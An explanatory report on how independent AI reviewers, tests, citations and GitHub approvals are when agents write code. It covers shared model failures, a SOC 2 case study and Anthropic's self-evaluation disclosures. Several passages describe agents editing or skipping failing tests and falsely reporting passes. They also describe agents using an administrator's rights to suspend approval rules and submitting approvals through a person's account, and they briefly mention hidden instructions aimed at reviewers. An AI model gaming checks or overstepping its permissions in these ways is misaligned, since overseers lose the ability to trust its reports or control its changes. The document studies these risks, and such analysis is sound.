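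Changing the language or the agent didn't remove the shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

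Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. But the circle mistake is a generation fault by the definitions used here, because the requirement was clear and the programs failed to meet it. Two other conditions were ambiguous because the specification didn't say how to measure an angle, and the two possible methods gave different answers in borderline cases.

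The researchers also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that building several versions with agents is worthwhile.

However, most of those faultless groups provide little evidence about diversity, because a group can't fail if two of its three programs never fail.

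| Group of three | Number of groups | Groups that never failed | Average failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two programs that never fail | 10,296 | 10,296 | 0 |
| At most one program that never fails | 7,000 | 1,548 | 324 |
| All groups | 17,296 | 11,844 | 131 |

Only 1,548 of the faultless groups were faultless because their programs failed on different inputs, which is 22% of the 7,000 groups where this could have happened. Part of the fall from 387 to 131 also comes from outvoting the one very bad program, since the other 47 programs failed on only 173 inputs on average. Outvoting a bad program helps, but a team could get much of the same benefit by testing the programs and discarding the worst.

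If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than one of the million inputs. It actually failed on 131, which is clearly better than a single program but hundreds of times worse than independence would give. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because two of their programs shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

The experiment used one specification, which had been public for decades, and each configuration wrote only one program. Like the original, it compared authors with each other, not with reviewers.

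### A broader test of shared failures

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and varied the prompt to ask for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on a larger set of tests that included edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

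On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of faulty solutions shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, and on edge cases 72% did. Solutions by the same model shared the most failures. Changing the language reduced the overlap a little, but changing the prompt, even to request something creative, made almost no difference.

The researchers then took a vote within each group of solutions and calculated the gain in reliability as a share of the gain that independent solutions would have produced. For example, if the vote raised reliability by four percentage points and a vote among independent solutions would have raised it by ten, the group achieved 40% of the possible benefit.

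| Solutions in the vote | Benefit achieved with three | Benefit achieved with five |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helped considerably, but gave less than half the benefit that independence would have. Overall reliability rose from 0.88 for single solutions to 0.91 with five. The benefit also depended on which models were paired. The best pair achieved 69% of the possible benefit with five solutions, while one pair of weak models did worse with a vote than without.

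Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Two programs that fail on different inputs may therefore come from the same misunderstanding.

In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. This seems to contradict Goel and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues averaged over pairs that often joined a strong model with a weak one, and a strong model avoids many simple errors that weak ones make.

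The overlap score may also exaggerate the difference. If two programs each fail the same one test out of ten, they score about 3, where 0 means independence. If one program fails one test and the other fails five, including that one, they score only about 1, even though the weaker program fails every test that the better one fails. This will often happen when a strong model is paired with a weak one. Two equally strong models from different companies may still share many of their mistakes.

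Neither experiment included the most capable models of 2026. Newer models would probably solve most of these contest problems, but that wouldn't show whether their errors on harder work are independent.

### An accurate reviewer or an independent one?

A less independent reviewer can still let through fewer faults. Suppose the refund agent has produced 100 faulty changes and the shop can choose between two reviewers. One runs on the same model as the agent, in a new conversation. It misses 10% of comparable faults from elsewhere but 20% of the agent's, so its coincident-failure ratio is 2 and it lets through 20 of the 100 faults. The other is an older model from another company. It misses 40% of faults whoever made them, so its ratio is 1, but it lets through 40.

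If the shop can run only one review, it should use the first reviewer, which misses 20 faulty changes, while the older model misses 40. The older model is probably the better choice for a second review. If the first reviewer runs again in another new conversation, it will probably miss most of the same faults and catch, say, two of the 20. The older model will catch 12 of them if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's.

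| Reviews | Faulty changes that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Older model from another company | 40 |
| Same model, new conversation | 20 |
| Same model, two new conversations | 18 |
| Same model, then the older model | 8 |

The weaker reviewer is the right choice for a second check, though not when there is only one check. The value of a second check depends on how many of the faults the first check missed it finds, and the reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

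This doesn't necessarily conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that no combination of models beat the best single one, which reached a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best pair. That study combined solutions by vote, so two wrong programs could overrule a right one. In a review where any objection stops the change, a weak reviewer can't overrule a strong one and can only add objections, though some will be mistaken. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objected to 5% of good changes, about 14% of good changes would receive at least one mistaken objection, and someone would have to deal with each one.

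### Can agents replace human reviewers?

Martin Monperrus, one of the researchers behind the 48 programs, argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. He lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. In his view, agents can serve all four at lower cost.

Monperrus makes a stronger case against the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must approve it. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so a queue forms and reviewers start to approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. The automation experiments described earlier give this some support. He also cites research on human code review from before agents were used, in which most comments concerned style and small improvements rather than deep faults in logic.

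The evidence that agents review well is weaker. Ghanem's paper reports no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench results, which show that agents can write patches that pass tests, not that they can find faults in someone else's. Better evidence comes from a 2025 competition he describes, held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Without human help, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. These results are evidence of accuracy, but they don't show whether the systems would have found the faults in their own code.

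Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewer from the same model family may share the generator's blind spots. His main safeguard is to have several agents review each change, ideally with different models and prompts, and to require all of them to agree. For security, he recommends specialised models. The experiments support using different models more than using different prompts, although the prompts tested were for writing code, not reviewing it.

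Unanimous approval also gives less protection than it seems to when reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.8% of faults. But if half of each reviewer's misses are faults that every available model overlooks, all three would miss slightly more than 10%, and adding more reviewers would hardly reduce that.

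Monperrus also accepts that someone could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, and that no complete defence exists. The planted comments in the self-attribution experiment influenced the agents that wrote the patches in a similar way. Several reviewers might follow the same hidden instruction, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of safety here too.

Ghanem would also let an agent merge ordinary code without human approval of each change, provided that automated tests and a reviewer from a different model lineage check it, someone has measured how independent that reviewer is, and the team can undo the merge. He would repeat the measurement after every update to either model, since a new version may have different weaknesses. For code that controls logins or encryption, he wants a person to review each change.

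Monperrus and Ghanem therefore agree on more than Monperrus's title suggests, and differ mainly over what a team needs to know before it relies on agents. Monperrus expects different models and prompts to supply enough independence, while Ghanem wants to see the coincident-failure ratio. The evidence favours Ghanem here, because the benefit of combining models varied so widely between pairs that nobody could have predicted it from the companies' names. However, his own proposal is also untested. He hypothesises that AI systems from the same substrate fail together across writing, defending and testing software.

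Ghanem would also leave any change to the specification to the person who owns the requirement, however good the AI reviewers become. Monperrus makes a related exception for changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". The refund rule is such a change, but nobody at the shop knew it.

An ordinary AI model could probably find the wrong start date if the shop gave it the published terms. It might report that the code counts from purchase and the terms count from delivery. Someone with authority over refunds would then have to decide whether to correct the code or change the terms.

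## Tests, sources and the specification they rest on

The refund agent's own tests all passed, although the code contained two faults. Testers call the source of a test's expected result the oracle. It can be a reference program, a list of worked answers, a published document or a person's judgement. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle that is both correct and independent of what is being tested. Ghanem calls this the central open problem of software testing.

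A check can't be more independent than its oracle, the source of its expected result. Suppose two Californians each buy a kettle on 1 March. One collects it the same day and asks for a refund at 6 p.m. on 31 March. The other receives it on 8 March and asks for a refund on 3 April. The shop owes both a refund, but the code refuses both. Whether a test reveals these errors depends on where its expected result came from.

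| Source of the expected results | Collected 1 March, request on the evening of 31 March | Delivered 8 March, request on 3 April |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Refusal, so the test passes | Refusal, so the test passes |
| The developer's request and the standing instructions | Refund, so the test fails and exposes the time zone | Refusal, so the test passes |
| The published terms and the standing instructions | Refund, so the test fails | Refund, so the test fails and exposes the start date |

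Tests written from the code record what it does now, so they will fail if someone later changes its behaviour by accident. But they can't show that the behaviour was right. Tests written from the request can catch the agent's slip, but once they pass, they give the developer one more reason to believe the wrong start date.

### When a model writes tests for faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much the source of the tests matters. They had five AI models solve programming tasks from three public collections. From the incorrect solutions, they dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the one with the fewest failures for each task, so the remaining faults were fairly hard to find. The models then wrote tests for these solutions. A test counted as finding the fault only if it failed on the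 faulty code and passed on a correct reference program.

Tests written from the task description found about 25% of the faults. When a model wrote the tests after the faulty code, in the same conversation, they found about 14%.

When the model was given both the description and the code, detection was on average 13 percentage points lower than with the description alone, and only about 2 points higher than with the code alone. The models seem to have relied on the code and made little use of the description. Asking them to reason step by step, or to check and correct their own tests, didn't close the gap.

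The researchers looked for simpler explanations. When the models worked from the description, they didn't write more tests, and their tests didn't run noticeably more of the code. These tests often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than other tests did, but they still found more faults. This suggests that their expected results were more often right, though the study didn't measure this directly. A test can run the line that contains the mistake and still pass if its expected result contains the same mistake.

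For one of the three collections, the researchers removed information from the descriptions or made the wording vague. Tests written from these descriptions alone still found 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code together.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports a similar effect with real bugs. The researchers took 318 faulty methods (small units of code) from open-source Java projects, along with the developers' fixed versions. Eleven models, two of them in two modes, wrote tests from either the faulty or the fixed version.

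| | Tests written from the faulty code | Tests written from the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that expose the bug | 2.98% | 8.51% |
| Tests that require the buggy behaviour | 3.84% | 0.46% |

Both figures are low because most tests covered behaviour that the bug didn't affect. But among the tests that gave different results on the two versions, those written from faulty code more often passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. One method was supposed to check whether two pieces of text were the same, but it reported identical text as different when the program stored the pieces in different kinds of object. A model that saw this code wrote a test that required the wrong result, so the test would fail once someone fixed the method.

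Better models may still have this problem. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests when given fixed code also tended to write the most tests that required the bug when given faulty code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that code can more easily mislead a model that understands it better. Most of the models were from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

The proposed remedy was to have the model describe what the method was probably meant to do, then remove the method's code before asking for tests. On average, the models exposed the bug in 73 of the 318 methods this way, compared with 45 when they saw the faulty code. When they saw both the description and the code, they exposed 52. When they saw neither and had to guess from the method's name and the surrounding code, they exposed 55, still more than with the faulty code in view.

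However, *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a description written from code still depends on that code. If the refund agent described its own rule, it would probably write "allows refunds up to 30 days after purchase", and the tests would check for that rule. The method works when the model can guess the right behaviour from general knowledge, as with comparing two pieces of text, but general knowledge doesn't include this shop's terms.

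Writing tests from the description instead of the code isn't enough to make them good. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written this way still missed three-quarters of the faults. A model that misread a task when writing the code may well misread it again when writing the tests, and different models can make the same mistakes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models an explicit description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger each fault. The corrected tests still found at most about 30% of the faults, though the researchers had deliberately kept the hardest ones.

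People don't necessarily write better tests than models. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that tests by a model with access to relevant project material detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the human-written tests it examined detected 17.2%. The comparison probably favors the model, because bugs that a project's own tests catch are less likely to end up in a collection of historical bugs. Still, a test's author and its oracle are separate matters, and a model with a good source can write better tests than a person who has none.

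Along with the passed tests, a developer may see a figure for coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. *LLM-Based Test Generation* describes evidence that coverage is a reasonable guide when the code is already correct, but a weaker one for finding existing bugs. The refund agent's tests could have run every line of the rule without revealing either fault.

### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

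Some tools check code against fixed rules, without a language model judging whether it looks right. A type checker that misses few type errors made by people will also miss few made by the agent, so for type errors it is independent in the sense used here. The table describes four such checks as a software team might normally use them.

| Check | What it compares | What it might find in the refund rule | Why the wrong start date passes |
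|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | How the code uses each value with the declared type of that value | A line that adds a date to a price | The purchase date and the delivery date are both dates |
| Static analyser, which examines code without running it | The code with patterns of known faults | A database query that an attacker could exploit | Counting from purchase isn't a known fault pattern |
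| Fuzzer, which runs the code on huge numbers of generated inputs | The program's behaviour with a basic rule, usually that it mustn't crash | A crash when an order has no delivery address | The code refuses the refund without crashing |
| Formal proof | The code with a mathematical statement of what it should do, for every possible input | The time-zone error, if the statement requires local time | The statement repeats the developer's rule |

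Ghanem says the weakness of these tools is their limited coverage, not a lack of independence. They miss faults that their rules don't cover, including most mistakes in business rules.

Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee of the four, and it shows the limit most clearly. Suppose the developer formally specifies that the shop must grant a refund if, and only if, the request comes within 30 days of purchase in the customer's local time. The proof will fail until the agent corrects the time zone. It will then succeed, proving that the code applies the wrong rule to every possible order. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with a proof that it meets its specification. The team that proved this stated that the result depends on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the start-up code.

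A team can extend the rules to cover its own requirements. The shop could, for example, give purchase dates and delivery dates different types and declare that the refund function accepts only a delivery date. The type checker would then reject the agent's code, but only because the person who wrote that declaration already knew that the 30 days run from delivery.

The tool's independence therefore helps less if the generator writes the rules. An agent that declares the types, chooses the analyser's settings or writes the formal statement can build its misunderstandings into them. *LLM-Based Test Generation* mentions a related problem with fuzzers, which need a small program to feed inputs to the code. If a model writes that program badly, a crash may come from how the program calls the code rather than from a fault that users could encounter.

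Reference programs have the same limit. Ron and colleagues judged 48 agent-written programs against their own reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. The specification left open how to measure an angle, so the reference program had to use some method, and a program that used another could fail for that reason alone. Testing against the reference could not show which method the specification's writers had intended.

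### Looking up a source

In a report or a legal brief, a citation often serves the purpose of a test. Suppose the shop's manager asks an AI system whether to lengthen the refund window, and the system cites a trade association's survey in which most customers who returned goods did so within ten days. The manager then asks the same system whether the citation is correct, and it says yes. This adds very little evidence, because a system that invented the survey may well also confirm that it is real.

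Opening the survey is a different kind of check because the trade association wrote it, and neither the manager nor the AI system influenced its contents. The manager can see whether the survey exists, whether it gives the figure, and whether the figure means what the report claims. For example, the survey might cover only clothing, or count the ten days from delivery when the report implies they run from purchase.

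An AI system can do this too, even the one that wrote the report, provided that it retrieves the survey and compares the claim with the text. It may misread the survey, particularly if it misread it the first time, but it is checking the claim against something outside itself. A human reviewer who reads only the passage quoted in the report has less to go on, because the generator chose the passage and may have altered it.

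The prompter can also supply the wrong source. If the manager had uploaded notes from the briefing that misled the developer, the report might correctly quote a line in them that counts the refund period from purchase. A reviewer who compared the quotation with the notes would find that they matched. As with the code, the reviewer could find the mistake only by checking the published terms.

Looking up citations also can't reveal what a report left out. A report may describe five surveys accurately and omit a sixth that contradicts them. To find the sixth, a reviewer has to search without starting from the report's references.

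### When the generator can change the result

Test results can also be unreliable because an agent with permission to edit a project can often edit its tests. If a colleague has written a test with the correct date, 7 April, the agent could change the date to 31 March, mark the test to be skipped, or alter the script that counts failures. It could also leave the tests alone and falsely state in its summary that they passed.

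An agent told to "make the tests pass" can do so by changing the tests, without any intention to deceive, and sometimes a test really is wrong. Records can also be misleading. At Bashi AI, for example, failed checks appeared as passes.

Even modest interference can matter a good deal. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and the tests catch 240 of them. All 700 good outputs pass along with 60 faulty ones, so 7.9% of the outputs that pass are faulty. Now suppose the agent turns a quarter of the 240 failures into passes. Another 60 faulty outputs get through, and the share rises to 14.6%. Anyone who still assumes the tests miss only 20% of faulty outputs will trust the result too much.

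The same problem arises when an AI company tests its own models. Two disclosures by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show different forms of it.

### A model that repaired its own tests

AI companies publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the company, under time pressure, used the model extensively through its coding agent Claude Code to debug the software that evaluated the model, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it.

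The company believes the risk wasn't significant because it considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It says it is monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

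The second reason is partly circular if any of its evidence came from evaluations that the model helped repair. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model, and their results should depend less on Anthropic's software.

Both reasons also concern deliberate sabotage, but ordinary errors can happen without a hidden goal. The refund agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone when it used UTC. Similarly, a model that repairs a scoring program may, without any bad intentions, treat a wrong answer as right because it would have given that answer itself.

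Scoring software sometimes needs correcting. After publication, Anthropic lowered several of the model's benchmark scores by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point because an improved detector had found cases of cheating that the original one missed. The changes may have had nothing to do with the model's repairs, but they show that a score depends on the program that calculates it.

The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail. He added that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

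Human judgement inside the company isn't necessarily a better oracle. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model could do a junior researcher's job. The company therefore relied more on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the survey results cited there provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the survey.

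### A model that rated its own share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

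Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index draws on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. In the system card, the model had repaired the measuring equipment, whereas here the company's models did the measuring themselves by rating Claude's work. If agents also wrote some of the records, the evidence and the judgement both came from the same source.

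Nobody can tell from the index alone which way this would bias the result. A model might give Claude too much credit for work that a person had largely planned, or miss work that left few traces in the records. A constant bias could make the 26% too high or too low, but it couldn't easily produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The trend is therefore more believable than the 26% figure itself, unless the raters or the records changed during that time.

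Anthropic says it published the figures because the public needs to see how far AI is building its own successors. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams so they can monitor measures like this one.

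Anthropic also published figures on oversight. Mint reports that an automatic monitor examined more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful, or that the monitor often missed it when they did, since the number of decisions a check blocks doesn't show how many it should have blocked.

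Giving an outside evaluator access to the evidence only partly helps people who lack that access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an evaluation with a high level of access to the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors, so readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

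### Reviewing the specification itself

If the tests, tools and citations all depend on what someone asked for, someone has to check the request itself. In the earlier example of 100 faulty outputs, 80 departed from the specification and 20 rested on the prompter's mistaken beliefs. Even perfect tests written from the specification would catch only the 80. A specification review that found half of the mistaken beliefs would reduce the other 20 to 10.

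The shop could carry out such a review before the agent writes any code. It would need the person responsible for the refund terms, who doesn't have to be able to read code. Showing that person the words "within 30 days" would achieve little, since they would probably agree, assuming it meant 30 days from delivery. The developer would assume a different start date, and neither would notice the disagreement.

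A worked example prevents this. The developer writes, "A kettle bought on 1 March and delivered on 8 March can be returned until 31 March." The person responsible for refunds checks that date against the published terms and points out that it is wrong. An AI system could help by listing questions the request leaves open, such as which event starts the return period and whose time zone applies. The answers should come from the terms or from someone with authority over them.

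The terms may themselves contain a mistake or conflict with consumer law. A lawyer could check them against the law, but only the shop can decide what it wants to promise.

Once the developer and the person responsible for refunds agree on the examples, the shop can judge the code against them. It then has to keep the developer and the agent from quietly replacing the agreed examples with their own versions.

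| What the check needs | A source outside the prompter and generator | What can happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The published terms, with worked examples that the person responsible for refunds has confirmed | The developer's mistaken start date becomes the standard |
| Reference answers | Dates that someone works out from the terms before seeing the code | The agent copies the code's results into its tests |
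| Control of the test results | Tests and scoring scripts that neither the developer nor the agent can change alone, and results that come directly from the system that runs them | The agent edits a failing test, or its summary reports a pass that never happened |

Keeping the tests away from the agent doesn't stop the developer from changing them wrongly. A developer who believes that the 30 days start at purchase will see the test for 7 April fail, conclude that the test is wrong, and may then change the only test that could have caught their mistake. The shop can't forbid all edits, because it will sometimes need to change a test, for instance when its terms change. But it can require someone else to compare the new expected date with the terms before the change takes effect.

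These restrictions needn't apply to every test. The agent can write dozens of routine tests, which will still catch crashes and accidental changes. Two protected examples would have been enough for the refund rule, one for the kettle delivered on 8 March and one for the customer who collected theirs on the day of purchase.

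## Approval rules and what a recorded approval proves

Even with protected tests, someone has to decide that the refund rule may go live. On GitHub, that decision is usually given as an approval. Manji describes an approval as a record of an account, a verdict, a time and a revision, which is the exact version of the code that the approver accepted. If a team makes approvals compulsory, GitHub blocks the merging of a change until enough accounts have approved it.

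A rule like this can enforce separation, because the platform only has to compare the author's account with the approver's. It can't enforce independence in the same way, because GitHub has no record of who told the colleague about the refund terms or whether the colleague read anything beyond the summary.

### Whose approval counts on GitHub

If a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change may approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the required number, so someone else has to approve as well. If GitHub only stopped authors from approving their own work, the developer's approval of the refund rule would count, because Copilot wrote it.

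GitHub's rule was stricter in July 2025, when the agent was still in preview, and didn't let the requester approve at all in projects that required approvals. Under the current rule, a change's history can contain an approval that had no effect on the merge, so anyone who counts approvals later has to find out who requested each change.

GitHub's search has also moved towards treating the requester as an author. When people search for their own pull requests, the results now include those that Copilot opened at their direction (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026).

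This rule ensures that at least one approver is someone other than the requester, whether or not the requester would have reviewed the change well. But it applies only to projects that require approvals, and it doesn't govern how the second person reviews. In the refund example, the colleague's approval would have counted in full.

With the option that GitHub introduced in September 2026, the second approver can instead be Copilot itself. By default, Copilot's reviewer leaves comments and an assessment of whether the change is ready, neither of which counts as an approval. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot's approval counts "the same way a teammate's approval would." Administrators can limit this to certain files, so the shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to its refund code. If someone adds to the change after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses.

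GitHub's guide to the Copilot reviewer does not specify whether its approval counts for changes that Copilot wrote. The reviewer can examine them, since GitHub extended its full review to the coding agent's pull requests in August. If its approval also counts, a developer could ask Copilot to write the refund rule, let Copilot approve it and merge it without any other person seeing it. GitHub would still not count the developer's own approval, but that would no longer mean a colleague had to review the change.

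| Who approves a change that the developer asked Copilot to write | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|
| The developer | No |
| A colleague with the right to approve | Yes |
| Copilot, with the default settings | Copilot doesn't submit one |
| Copilot, with approvals turned on | The guide doesn't settle it for changes that Copilot wrote |

A team that wants a second person can leave the option off until GitHub clarifies this.

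Two settings also make Copilot's reviewer less independent of the work it reviews than its separate name in the record suggests. First, the reviewer follows the project's written instructions as they appear in the version that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also lets a change alter the standard for its own review. If the refund agent replaced "count days in the customer's local time" with "count days in UTC", the reviewer would read the new wording and might well accept the time-zone error. Second, the reviewer by default uses the same setup file as the coding agent to prepare its working environment. A project can give the reviewer its own setup file, and administrators could prevent Copilot from approving any change to the instructions.

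With this option on, an approval no longer guarantees that a second person approved the work. How independent the review is depends on how much the reviewing model has in common with the model that generated the work, and the approval doesn't record that.

### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

GitHub can discount the requester's approval because Copilot has its own identity and GitHub records who gave it the task. Other agents work through the account of whoever runs them, so the platform can't distinguish the agent's work from that person's. Manji's *Who Approved This?* examines a company where this happened on a large scale.

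Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential documents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. One criterion is that the company authorises, tests and approves its changes in a controlled way. Bashi AI chose to offer approval by someone other than the change's author as its evidence, although the criterion doesn't require a second reviewer.

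The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged code. None of these agents had its own GitHub account, so they used his. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents, either because they carry an explicit marker or because they came from his account. Another 63 came from a bot that updates software libraries, and he excludes them from the main analysis.

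From 3 October, GitHub enforced the approval rule for everyone, including administrators. Between then and the end of the study, the team made 263 non-bot merges into the main branch, its shared line of code. Manji checked each one against GitHub's records. Every merge met the company's written rule, because the exact version merged had an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of the required tests.

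| Whose approval the merge rested on | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account, through his agents | 185 |
| An engineer's account | An engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account only | An engineer's account, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's account only | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27% of the total. Manji had saved the transcripts of his agents' sessions, which show that an agent submitted the approval in each case. Most of the approvals that agents submitted through his account came from a script that first confirmed the automated checks had passed.

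In 57 cases, one agent helped write the change and another submitted the only approval, but GitHub's record looked like an agreement between two people. All the agents ran on Claude Code. If only the reviewing agent examined the change, it may well have shared the authoring agent's weaknesses, even though it worked in a separate session.

### What the records could not show

Manji himself decided to approve some of those 71 changes, and an agent passed on his decision. He left other approvals to agents that he had told to review critically. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's record is the same in both cases. The transcripts show which agent issued a command, but not who made the decision.

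Even assuming that an engineer personally decided on each of the other 192 merges, a second person could have decided on anywhere from 73% to 100% of the changes. That assumption is also uncertain, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

He asked both engineers how they reviewed. One said that agents read the changes, ran tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. He also asked whether they had read and understood every changed line. On a five-point scale, this engineer chose 3 and the other chose 4. A person who checks an agent's findings can reject a false alarm, but is less likely to notice a fault that the agent did not mention.

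A recorded approval can also omit a condition the reviewer set. The first engineer approved two changes written by agents "with one precondition", a correction to a figure that users could otherwise have mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, which removed the obstacle to merging, and Manji's account merged both changes without the correction. The engineer should have requested changes instead, because GitHub can treat such a request as an objection.

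An engineer once approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. The engineer may have read the pull requests carefully beforehand, or may have relied mainly on an agent's draft. When an agent can write the review, its length doesn't show which happened.

Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they compared a change with something outside it. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although it had passed in the official run. The other gave the example of trying values at the limits of what the program accepts. The first engineer said the least useful reviews only confirmed what the automated tests had already shown. GitHub records all of these reviews as the same kind of approval.

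The study also found that the rule didn't cover every branch and that, before 3 October, agents had used Manji's administrator rights to suspend it for individual merges. An approval record is therefore good evidence only if the people and agents subject to the rule can't switch it off.

### The researcher as subject

Manji is the sole author of the paper, which is about the use of his own account. He directed the agents, had administrator rights and chose which incidents to record. He also manages the two engineers who answered his questions, which may have made them less critical. Claude helped him analyse the data and draft the paper, so the same family of AI systems did the work, approved some of it and helped report on it. Manji says he checked every reported figure and takes responsibility for the claims.

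His main finding still seems fairly credible. It is awkward for a company about to be audited, so he had little reason to exaggerate it. He also took the counts from GitHub's records and saved transcripts, not from memory. In a spot check of 15 matches between an agent's command and an approval, all 15 were correct, as were 14 of 15 in a similar check of merges.

His explanations deserve more caution. He says some of the 71 approvals contained his own decisions, but nobody else can confirm this. Agents also wrote part of the company's change log, which he used to date events. The transcripts and product code are confidential, although he plans to release the analysis scripts. He suggests having one of the engineers rerun those scripts as a better check. An outsider with access to the records would be better still, since the engineers work for him.

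The case covers one small company, where full enforcement lasted only two weeks. It shows that a faultless approval record can fail to identify who made the decision, but not how common this is elsewhere.

### How to record a decision

Manji's first remedy is to give agents their own accounts. This isn't enough, because on GitHub any account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so the team also needs a rule about whose approvals count. GitHub lets a project name "code owners" who must approve changes to particular files. If that list contains only people, agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule.

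Only people should then be able to change the protection settings. Manji also recommends requiring someone other than the person who made the latest addition to approve it. Otherwise, someone could add to a colleague's change and then approve the result.

A note that reads "the technical lead approved this" proves little if an agent can write it. Manji argues that a record of a person's decision counts as evidence only if it comes through a channel that agents can't use. A separate login that no agent holds would work.

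These measures would fix the problem at Bashi AI, because each approval would show that a person had taken responsibility for it. They would also ensure separation and make accountability clearer. But they wouldn't show how the person reached the decision, and someone who approves whatever an agent recommends would satisfy all of them.

Manji therefore adds that a team should say what an approval means. At Bashi AI, by one engineer's account, an approval meant that the engineer had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, without necessarily reading every line. A more useful approval of the refund rule might read, "I worked out two return dates from the published terms, and the code gives the same dates." A colleague could still write this without working out the dates, but it is specific enough for someone else to check.

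Most of these proposals are untested. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using Manji's account. He planned to give them their own identity before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals the agents had submitted.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

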